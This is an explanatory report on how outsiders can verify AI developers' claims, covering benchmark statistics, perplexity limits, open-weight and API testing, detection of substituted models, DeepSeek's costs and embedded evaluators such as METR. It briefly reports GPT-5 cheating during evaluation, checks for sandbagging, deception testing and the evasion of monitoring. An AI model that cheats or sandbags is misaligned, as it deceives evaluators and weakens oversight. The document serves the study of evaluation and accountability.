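The right score depends on what the claim is for. If the concern is whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the lenient score is the relevant one, because one success in ten may be enough to cause harm. A company that wants a model to pay its invoices unsupervised needs the strict score.

The score also depends on the choice of scoring rule. If a model writes 50 programs and each passes nine of its ten checks, the model scores 90% with partial credit and zero if a program has to pass every check. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 55%.

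### How many tasks are enough

A model that solves 30 of 50 tasks scores 60%, but it would probably score somewhat differently on another 50 tasks of the same kind. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this uncertainty, gives a 95% range of roughly 46% to 72% for the model's true success rate. A second model that solved 34 of the 50 might be better, or the difference might be due to chance. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many tasks.

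The same formula applies to audits. If Chaudhury's 61 claims were a random sample of developers' claims, the share that is directly verifiable could be from about 13% to 33%. Mahule's 412 claims give a narrower range, 33.5% to 42.8%. Neither range accounts for the fact that another auditor might have graded the same claims differently.

Small tests are especially weak support for the claim that a model "cannot" do something. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails all 50 tasks in a test is (1 − p)^50. This chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 6%, so a model that scored zero could still have a true success rate near 6%, which would give it nearly a one in two chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. By the same standard, zero successes in n tasks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes around 3,000 tasks.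 GPT-6 Astra's 0% for exceeding its authorised target is hard to interpret for the same reason without knowing how many cases OpenAI ran.

Testing a claim that a model cannot do a dangerous task also requires choosing test tasks that the model must be able to do to succeed at the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that failure at a stand-in task is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires success at it. If the model could cause the same harm another way, even 3,000 failures at the stand-in task would not show that it is safe. They want regulators to make developers publish the assumption that the stand-in task is necessary, and others like it, and justify them to outside experts.

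### Who chose the questions

A developer who picks the questions can raise a score without changing the model. If the model solves 50 of 100 candidate questions and the developer then discards 30 of the failures as badly worded, the score rises to 50 out of 70, or 71%. This is hard to police because some of the 30 may really have been badly worded. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that non-technical details also affect evaluation results, and draws a comparison with the disclosure of conflicts of interest in academic research.

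*Humanity's First Exam* has the opposite bias. Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, and they wanted failures with "shock value". The benchmark is therefore good at finding inconsistency, but a model that fails 8% of the families won't fail 8% of the easy questions people normally ask. An OpenAI model came first, even though Google wrote the exam and entered its own models.

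Test questions that were in the training data cause a different problem, because the model may remember the answers. Suppose a model can solve 40% of fresh questions, but has memorised the answers to 15 of the 50 on a test. It would get those 15 right, plus 14 of the remaining 35, for a score of 58%. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and published only about a fifth of them. ARC Prize also keeps some of its test sets private. A dispute over the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath concerned a developer's access to the questions.

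Stanford HAI recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match, even when the test questions are clean. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that companies often use to support claims about "reasoning" in general. A developer could answer all seven checklist questions about a GPQA score and still be overclaiming.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

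Given how much benchmark scores depend on the set-up, it's tempting to look for a measure that doesn't need one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed such a measure on 22 November. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a test text has N tokens, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th token before seeing it, then

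log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A lower figure is better. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's figure as about 0.99, so the geometric mean probability the model gave the correct next token was about 37%. Pachocki expects new and unforeseen capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, where the probability would be about 50%. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

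The measure needs no scaffold, repeated attempts or human grader, but the choice of text still matters. KIberblick notes that OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total log-loss of 900. If one divides the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing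 the total log-loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily provide a shared dataset as well.

A deeper objection comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things like solving problems and writing working code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used, which pair log-perplexity (also called pretraining loss) with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities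 Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. This is a serious weakness because regulators and rivals would want a limit to support the claim that a model *cannot* do something.

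A developer that wants to stay under a limit also has a reason to make its model look weak, which is easy to do on this measure. Larsen and colleagues imagine a capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero. Auditors would spot that trick, but probably not every subtler one. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend.

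Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits. Perplexity seems useful for tracking one company's pretraining over time if the company keeps the same text and tokens throughout, but it's a poor substitute for testing what the finished system can do. Kaplan would add a capability score measured after all training, checks on how well models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI contributes to the pace of AI research. The capability score would include gains from reinforcement learning, but someone would have to set the scaffold, token budget and number of attempts for each benchmark. Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the laboratories, where they could check these figures for models that the public can't use.

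## Giving others the model: open weights and API access

When a developer publishes a model's weights, sceptics can check its test scores themselves, without an auditor or the developer's permission. That makes open weights useful evidence even for a rival government (officials have tested Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3).

### Running a downloaded model

A sceptic who wants to test an open-weights model needs a computer big enough to run it. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they fill 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the memory of a server with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips, so the sceptic has to rent two such servers or use a compressed copy. The sceptic can check the number of weights without running the model, though. Epoch AI, a research group, multiplied together the dimensions in the model's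 configuration file and found about 650 billion weights in its largest components, which fits the total that DeepSeek reported.

The next step is to reproduce the published scores with the developer's settings. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, reports that its own API scored 98.4% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. To get a comparable score, a tester has to set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to 1.0, and top-p, which rules out the least likely tokens, to 0.95. The tester also has to allow 98,304 tokens per answer and average the score over 32 runs. A limit of 10,000 tokens would cut off the longer solutions and probably lower the score, even with the same weights.

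Reproducing the published score on a downloaded model shows that the developer reported it honestly, but the questions may have been in its training data. Testers therefore add new questions. The downloaded file doesn't change, so it can't contain the answer to a question written after the download. The developer never sees the new questions either, so testers can reuse them on later models.

Finally, the sceptic can fine-tune the model, which matters most for claims that the model cannot do something. DeepSeek, for example, took the base version of V3 and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this raised its score on the 2024 AIME problems from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers combined several answers to each problem. The training took about 101,000 chip-hours, or $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price of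 $2 an hour. Anyone with the base weights, the money and enough skill could have attempted the same, so the original 15.6% was a poor guide to what people could do with the release.

### When the scores don't match

A sceptic who gets a lower score than the developer can't yet conclude that the developer exaggerated, because wrong settings can also lower a score. When users complained of odd benchmark results for the K2 Thinking model, the Kimi team traced a significant portion of the cases to wrong settings, and then changed its own API to enforce the right ones.

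Compression causes other failures. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so a 671-gigabyte model might fit in half the space, but it can damage the model. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines quantized files in public model collections that don't work at all. A very low score may therefore be due to a faulty file.

The pattern of failures often points to their cause. Moonshot chose six checks to expose particular faults. One confirms that the API applies the requested settings. Another uses mathematics problems with very long answers, which reveal memory bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. If a model does well on short answers and badly on long ones, the tester should suspect the software before the weights. The full set took about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers, or 240 chip-hours, which would cost $480 at $2 per chip-hour.

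Most people use large models through hosting companies, which can introduce errors of their own. Moonshot found widespread differences between its own API and other companies' versions of the same model, and it worries that users will mistake a hosting company's errors for defects in the model.

This also lets developers blame any bad result on the tester's set-up. A developer can remove that excuse by publishing a complete set-up that produces the claimed score. If competent testers use it and still fall short, the claim becomes doubtful. When the developer's scaffold is private, testers have only the weights, so it is harder to rule out weaker elicitation as the reason for a lower score.

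### DeepSeek's training costs

Releasing a model's weights lets others check what it can do, but not what it cost to train. DeepSeek released the weights of R1, its reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Anyone could then test it against OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI judged the two similar on benchmarks. DeepSeek had also reported that V3, the model underneath R1, took less than $6 million to train, but nobody could check that figure by running the model. DeepSeek didn't publish a training cost for R1 itself until September.

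| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost first published | December 2024 | September 2025 |
| H800 chip-hours | 2.788 million | 147,000 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $5.576 million | $294,000 |
| What it covers | Pretraining, extension to longer texts, and a little post-training | Reinforcement learning and the creation of training examples |
| What it leaves out | Earlier research and experiments | V3 itself, and preparatory experiments on a smaller model |

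Both figures are chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price, so neither includes salaries. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) stated the main exclusion plainly, but people soon repeated the $6 million figure as the price of catching up with American companies that had spent billions. CSIS, a Washington think tank, rightly objected to that comparison in *DeepSeek*, but also wrote that the figure left out post-training, which DeepSeek's breakdown includes as its own line (5,000 chip-hours).

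Outsiders could at least check whether the V3 figure was possible. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Epoch AI calculated that DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could have trained the model in the reported 55 days while running at about 23% of their maximum speed. That speed is unremarkable, and Epoch thought the cost was, if anything, high for such a model. If DeepSeek had claimed 500,000 chip-hours, the chips would have had to run at more than 120% of their maximum speed, which is impossible.

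*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gave a second estimate of about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. Its cost estimate was $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's, mostly because it assumed cheaper computing.

Both estimates rely on DeepSeek's own account of how much text it used. In a footnote to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the size of a model is verifiable but the number of training tokens isn't. If DeepSeek had secretly trained on 30 trillion tokens, the cost would have roughly doubled and the weights would have been the same size. The arithmetic shows that DeepSeek's account is consistent but doesn't establish that it is true.

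R1 was harder to estimate because DeepSeek had published less about it. In early 2025, Epoch AI guessed that the R1 stage cost $1 million, more than three times what DeepSeek later reported. Epoch had assumed that the model generated about 524 million answers in the main round of reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek's later figures imply about 5 million. Other errors must have cancelled most of this hundredfold overestimate, so Epoch was a bit lucky to get so close.

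Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. They believed that the company had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a family that includes the H800, shared with the hedge fund it came from. These estimates don't contradict the $5.576 million figure, because they cover the company's wider spending rather than one model's training run. They do mean that a rival with $6 million and no research programme couldn't have done the same thing.

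### How rivals, officials and markets reacted

Rivals mostly accepted that the model was good. OpenAI's Sam Altman called R1 "an impressive model, particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman downplays impact of DeepSeek*. Amodei agreed that V3 came close to American models on some tasks, but put it level with models that were seven to ten months older, and disputed the comparison of costs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost Anthropic a few tens of millions of dollars, far from billions. (Amodei was also arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China, and had an interest in showing that DeepSeek's success didn't make them pointless.)

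People believed or doubted the cost claim depending on whom they already trusted. Elon Musk doubted DeepSeek's account of its chips, as Fortune (2025) reported, and so did Ted Mortonson, a technology strategist at the investment bank Baird, who put little trust in what Chinese companies say. People tend to judge the speaker in this way when they can't test the statement.

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025 over concerns about DeepSeek, erasing $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then (*Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025)). Meyer (2025) recounts that US stocks lost more than $1 trillion in total and that President Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries". DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month earlier without causing a similar panic. A plausible explanation is that investors found the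 unverifiable cost figure more credible once anyone could test R1 and see its strong performance.

Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* found both alarm and doubt in Congress. By April, the House Select Committee on China had demanded that Nvidia explain DeepSeek's use of its chips. Nvidia was a sensible place to look for evidence, because a chip supplier's sales records bear on which chips a developer used, which can't be determined from the model's weights.

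### Testing through an API

Outsiders with only API access are limited to black-box testing, in which they study the outputs without seeing the computation that produced them. This access is nearly as good as having the weights when the claim is that a system *can* do something. A customer who sends fifty new programming problems and gets forty working programs back within minutes can rule out leaked answers and human help.

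API access is much weaker evidence that a model cannot do something. Outsiders can't fine-tune the model unless the provider offers it, and they can reach it only through the provider's software, which may add hidden instructions or block certain requests. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies examined commercial APIs for two open-weight models. They set aside ten of the 36 APIs they could fully classify because these served heavily compressed weights, inserted their own instructions or ignored the temperature the customer requested. One model developer's own API discouraged the model from reusing words, which would change its answers.

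A safety filter can distort a score more drastically. Suppose a model could answer 60 of 100 dangerous questions, and a filter blocks 80 of the 100 whether or not the model knows the answer. A tester would get about 12 answers. That score accurately describes the product while the filter works, but anyone who stole the weights or bypassed the filter would have a model that scores 60. A developer that claims its *model* can't help an attacker should therefore let somebody test it without the filter.

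Providers also choose their customers, and they often don't want rivals. The Hill notes that OpenAI's terms forbid distilling its models into competing ones. A rigorous test by a rival looks much like distillation, since both involve sending thousands of hard questions and keeping the answers. Patel and colleagues expected that providers might start checking customers' identities to prevent copying. Such checks would also keep out rivals who only wanted to verify a claim.

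A company that can't buy access directly may try a reseller, but then it doesn't know which model it is getting. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) investigates "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. One sold models labelled GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, and statistical tests showed that neither matched the official version on mathematics or science questions. A laboratory that used that service to evaluate OpenAI's models could have misjudged them.

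### Releases to selected users

Some developers give a model only to users they have picked, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. They have ordinary reasons to do this, such as limiting misuse or finding faults before launch. Moonshot, for example, gives hosting companies early access so that those companies can check their own systems before customers use them.

When only some users have access to a model, everyone else depends on their reports. Those users may want to keep their access, and their contracts may restrict what they publish. If 20 partners try a model and only the five who love it speak up, outsiders hear five endorsements and no complaints. Outsiders would learn more if the developer said how many partners it had and let all of them publish bad results. Praise is also more credible when it comes from a partner that could easily buy from a competitor.

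### Checking which model is answering

Someone who tests a model through an API can't be sure it is the one the claim describes. A hosting company can save money by quietly serving a compressed or cheaper model. A developer can also update a model without changing its name, so customers in June may get a different version from the one an evaluator tested in March. A single answer rarely reveals such a change, so researchers have developed tests that compare many answers.

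Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one sample of answers from the API and another from a reference, such as the published weights, using the same prompts. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two samples is then

(average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the API) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

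If pairs of reference answers agree at 6 positions on average, pairs of API answers at 8, and mixed pairs at 5, the distance is 6 + 8 − 2 × 5 = 4. If both samples came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be near zero. To learn how large a distance can arise by chance, the testers repeatedly draw two samples from the reference model and measure the distance between them. They flag the API if its distance from the reference model is larger than nearly all of these chance distances.

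With ten answers to each of 25 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time in the median case. (Watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's text.) The test did much worse against the mildest form of compression, 16-bit weights. It detected every swap to an unrelated model and about three-quarters of swaps between certain closely related models.

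Gao and colleagues then tested 31 APIs from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11. At the 1% false-alarm rate they used, chance alone would flag about 0.3 of 31 honest APIs, and each test cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, which passed every test. The researchers disclosed this and said they had shared nothing with the companies beforehand.)

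An API can be flagged without its provider cheating or its answers being worse. At the time, only two of the companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers, but some of the differences may have come from honest mistakes in the settings. On a programming test, the distance between two APIs' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores.

The test is much less sensitive when a provider substitutes another model for only some requests. If a share ρ of requests goes to the substitute, and the full distance between the two models is D, the expected distance is ρ²D, so 10% substitution leaves only a hundredth of the signal. When TokenRhythm recalibrated the test to tolerate the various settings that honest providers use, the test never detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. A newer method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based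 Uniformity Test* (2025), which checks where the API's answer ranks among answers from the genuine model, also never detected it.

*API-TAIL* looks for individual odd answers instead. The tester runs the claimed model locally and measures how unlikely each of the API's answers is under that model. An honest provider's settings shift all the answers together, so the method first finds the single temperature that best centres the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too unlikely, and flags the API if there are more of them than honest settings would produce.

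On 26 honest APIs, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, the method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases, for less than 16 cents in API charges. In one of the other three, the substitute for Qwen3.8-27B was its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, running on the developer's own platform under ordinary user settings. There, the method never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. An older version of the same model is an obvious substitute for a provider to use.

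Even a 6.9% false-alarm rate can mislead if cheating is rare. If 100 of 1,000 APIs cheat and a test catches all of them, it would also flag up to 62 of the 900 honest ones, so more than a third of the accusations could be false. Repeating the test on the flagged APIs with fresh prompts would cut the 62 to about four, unless an honest provider uses an unusual setting that triggers a false alarm every time.

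Quantization remains hard to detect reliably. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that successful detection depends on the questions and the model. Providers can also try to recognise a test and answer it with the genuine model. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence than failing one, and *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating a pass as proof that a provider is serving the model faithfully.

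Closed models are harder to check because outsiders don't have the reference weights that *API-TAIL* needs. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing an API's answers with its earlier ones, which would reveal a change but not whether the first version was genuine. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) offers a cheap way to collect such records, using answers that are each a single token long. When asked for a random number, language models return some numbers more often than others, and the most frequent numbers differ between models. An evaluator could store a few thousand of these answers when it tests a model, and customers could later check whether the model they are using returns numbers with similar frequencies.

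### Comparing the two routes

| | Open weights | Public API | Selected users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can test | Anyone with the hardware and skill | Customers the provider accepts | Partners the developer picks |
| What they test | The model itself, with any changes they like | The model plus the provider's settings and filters | Whatever the agreement allows |
| Who sees the questions | The tester | The tester and the provider | Usually the tester and the developer |
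| Can they repeat the test later? | Yes, on the same file | Only while the provider serves that version | Only while their access lasts |
| Can the developer withdraw access? | No | Yes | Yes |

Open weights are clearly stronger evidence of performance than API access, especially for an audience the developer would rather not serve. API access is enough for a customer who wants to know whether a product works, and it saves them the expense of running a huge model.

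Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that users had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by September 2025. DeepSeek can't recall those copies, so critics can still rerun the original tests. Once a company retires a closed model, outsiders can't rerun tests to settle disputes about its old scores. A developer that won't release weights could at least promise to keep each version it makes claims about available for a year or two.

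## Having an outside evaluator test the model

A developer that won't release its model's weights can still let an outside evaluator examine the model in private and report the results. This is most useful for unreleased systems and secret methods, which the public can't test for itself. Readers then have to trust the evaluator rather than the developer. How much they should trust the evaluator depends on what it gets to see, who pays it, who picks the tests, and who can edit, delay or suppress the report.

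### What a paid certifier has reason to reveal

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a single certifier paid by the sellers it certifies. The certifier never lies, but it sets its fee and decides in advance how much detail to publish. It can make the most money by publishing very little.

Suppose again that laboratories' quality lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that a certifier publishes each client's exact quality for a fee of k. The fee works like the cost of disclosure in Verrecchia's model, so laboratories with quality below 2k don't apply, and the remaining share, 1 − 2k, pay the fee. The certifier's income is highest at a fee of 0.25, when half of the laboratories pay and it earns an average of 0.125 per laboratory, counting those that don't pay.

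Now suppose the certificate shows only that the certifier tested the laboratory, and that rivals assume any laboratory without one has a quality of 0. If every laboratory has the certificate, rivals value each of them at the average, 0.5. Every laboratory, whatever its quality, will then pay 0.49 to avoid being valued at 0. The certifier earns almost four times as much as before, and rivals learn nothing. A developer's statement that "outside experts tested the model before launch", with no results attached, is about as uninformative as this certificate.

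Lizzeri found that a monopoly certifier may reveal only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, but that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, because a strong laboratory will prefer a certifier that shows how strong it is. Competition helps less if certifiers can overstate their findings, because developers may then look for the most lenient one.

The usual reply is that certifiers depend on their reputations and want repeat business. How well this works depends on how many clients they have. Suppose a certifier earns 20 a year and would lose all of it if caught flattering a client. If a client that pays 1 threatens to leave over a bad report, the certifier should refuse to change the report as long as the chance of exposure is above 5%. If the client pays 10, the chance has to be above 50%. There are only a few frontier developers, so a certifier that depended on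 their fees would be close to the second case. *Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) reached a similar conclusion about credit-rating agencies, finding that reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from elsewhere.

Some AI evaluators avoid the problem by not charging developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Such an evaluator still needs developers to give it access to their models, and losing that access could hurt it as much as losing a client would hurt an evaluator that charges.

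### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original problems that can take professional mathematicians hours or days. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored 25.2%. No earlier model had scored above 2%. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

It also emerged in January that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to most of the solutions, although Epoch was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions it would withhold. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally. Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known OpenAI was involved. Epoch conceded that it should have been more open with them.

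When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test and got about 10%. Epoch suggested the gap might have arisen because OpenAI used a better scaffold or more computing time, or because the problems differed. OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. OpenAI staff said they had also changed the model before release, tuning it for speed and everyday use. OpenAI had said the previous December that its top score came from aggressive computing settings, and its chart included a lower score close to Epoch's later result.

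The change of questions can't explain the whole gap if the later set still contained the original problems. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers, which would be about 16% of 290 even if the model solved none of the added problems. In that case, the scaffold, the computing time or the model must also have contributed to the gap.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch's lower score is mild evidence that it didn't, since a model that had memorised the answers would probably have remembered many of them in April. The problem was the secrecy, because readers in December could not know that the company reporting the record had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the answers. Both scores could be genuine, but Epoch's 10% was the better guide for anyone who wanted to use the released model.

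### Grading the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that their models scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Each model solved five of the six problems. Different people marked each model's answers.

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July. It had recruited three former Olympiad medallists, who marked each proof independently and then agreed unanimously on a score. Google DeepMind announced its result two days later, having arranged for the Olympiad's own coordinators to mark its model's answers by the same criteria as the students'. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody could claim a medal without using the official marking guidelines.

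Luong was hardly neutral, but the objection had some force, because 35 was exactly the cut-off for gold. If a stricter marker had a 5% chance of taking a point off each of the five solutions, the chance of dropping to silver would be

1 − 0.95^5 = 0.23.

OpenAI reduced this problem by publishing the proofs, so other mathematicians could mark them too. Its panel's marks were good evidence that the proofs were correct, but weaker evidence for the exact score. The official marks Google DeepMind received were better evidence for both.

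Official marking didn't establish how the models had produced the answers. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, cautioned that the organisers couldn't validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether any humans helped. Both companies said their models had worked within the students' time limit of two 4.5-hour sessions. To check that, an evaluator would have had to be present, or at least have access to the computer logs.

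### How far inside the evaluator can see

The shallowest form of access is the API that customers use, perhaps some days before customers get it. A version without safety filters is better, because the filters can distort API scores. Some evaluators have had more than 20 working days with a model before its release and others less than a week, and a rushed team will probably elicit less of the model's capability.

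Many models produce written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often hide the raw version from customers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how access to GPT-5's reasoning helped its evaluators conclude that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. The same access also exposed many cases of the model cheating. Such access helps evaluators check claims that a model cannot do something, provided that the written reasoning fairly records what the model is doing. METR also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist" about whether the test results could be misleading. The answers were still OpenAI's own claims, but specific answers are riskier to fake than a general assurance.

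Evaluators may also need earlier versions of the model. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it gave outside testers early versions of o3 as well as the launch candidates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version comes too late, because companies use models internally long before they release them. Apollo, which tests models for deception, points to a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face that arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the paper's conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

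Companies began to allow this kind of testing in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to the models' raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Documents and staff interviews are the deepest form of access, and some claims can't be tested without them. For example, an evaluator can't find out how much AI is speeding up a company's research by prompting the model.

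### METR's staff at Anthropic

Before October 2026, outside reviewers often worked on terms that gave the developer a lot of control. METR (2025) removed a reference to a confidential draft from one review at OpenAI's request, though it didn't change its conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, but the right to veto weakens a favourable review even if the company never uses it. If half of a company's reviews are unfavourable and it vetoes half of those, two-thirds of the reviews that outsiders see will be favourable.

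Outside evaluators have published unfavourable reviews. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Readers can learn more from this review than from a pass mark, because METR assessed the claim separately from Anthropic's argument for it.

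Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team now had "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over the team's conclusions but kept the right to require redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several other organisations.

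Three weeks later, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

METR had also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI had sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but readers could have assumed a much lower figure, such as 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's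 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. An evaluator who had not seen the private figures could not have made these corrections.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public still can't see it. METR could disclose the redactions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

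A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the omitted material could help other developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that secrets kept from the public needn't be kept from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Anthropic could also give outsiders a check on METR, without publishing anything, by letting a second evaluator read the same evidence.

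In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the people it evaluates. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and the rules for accountants would probably disqualify some of these staff. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it hasn't become lenient so far. Gyges's stronger objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Even government testers depend on cooperation, as Anthropic's refusals to submit models to Britain's AI Security Institute show.

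### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced narrower agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a particular piece of work.

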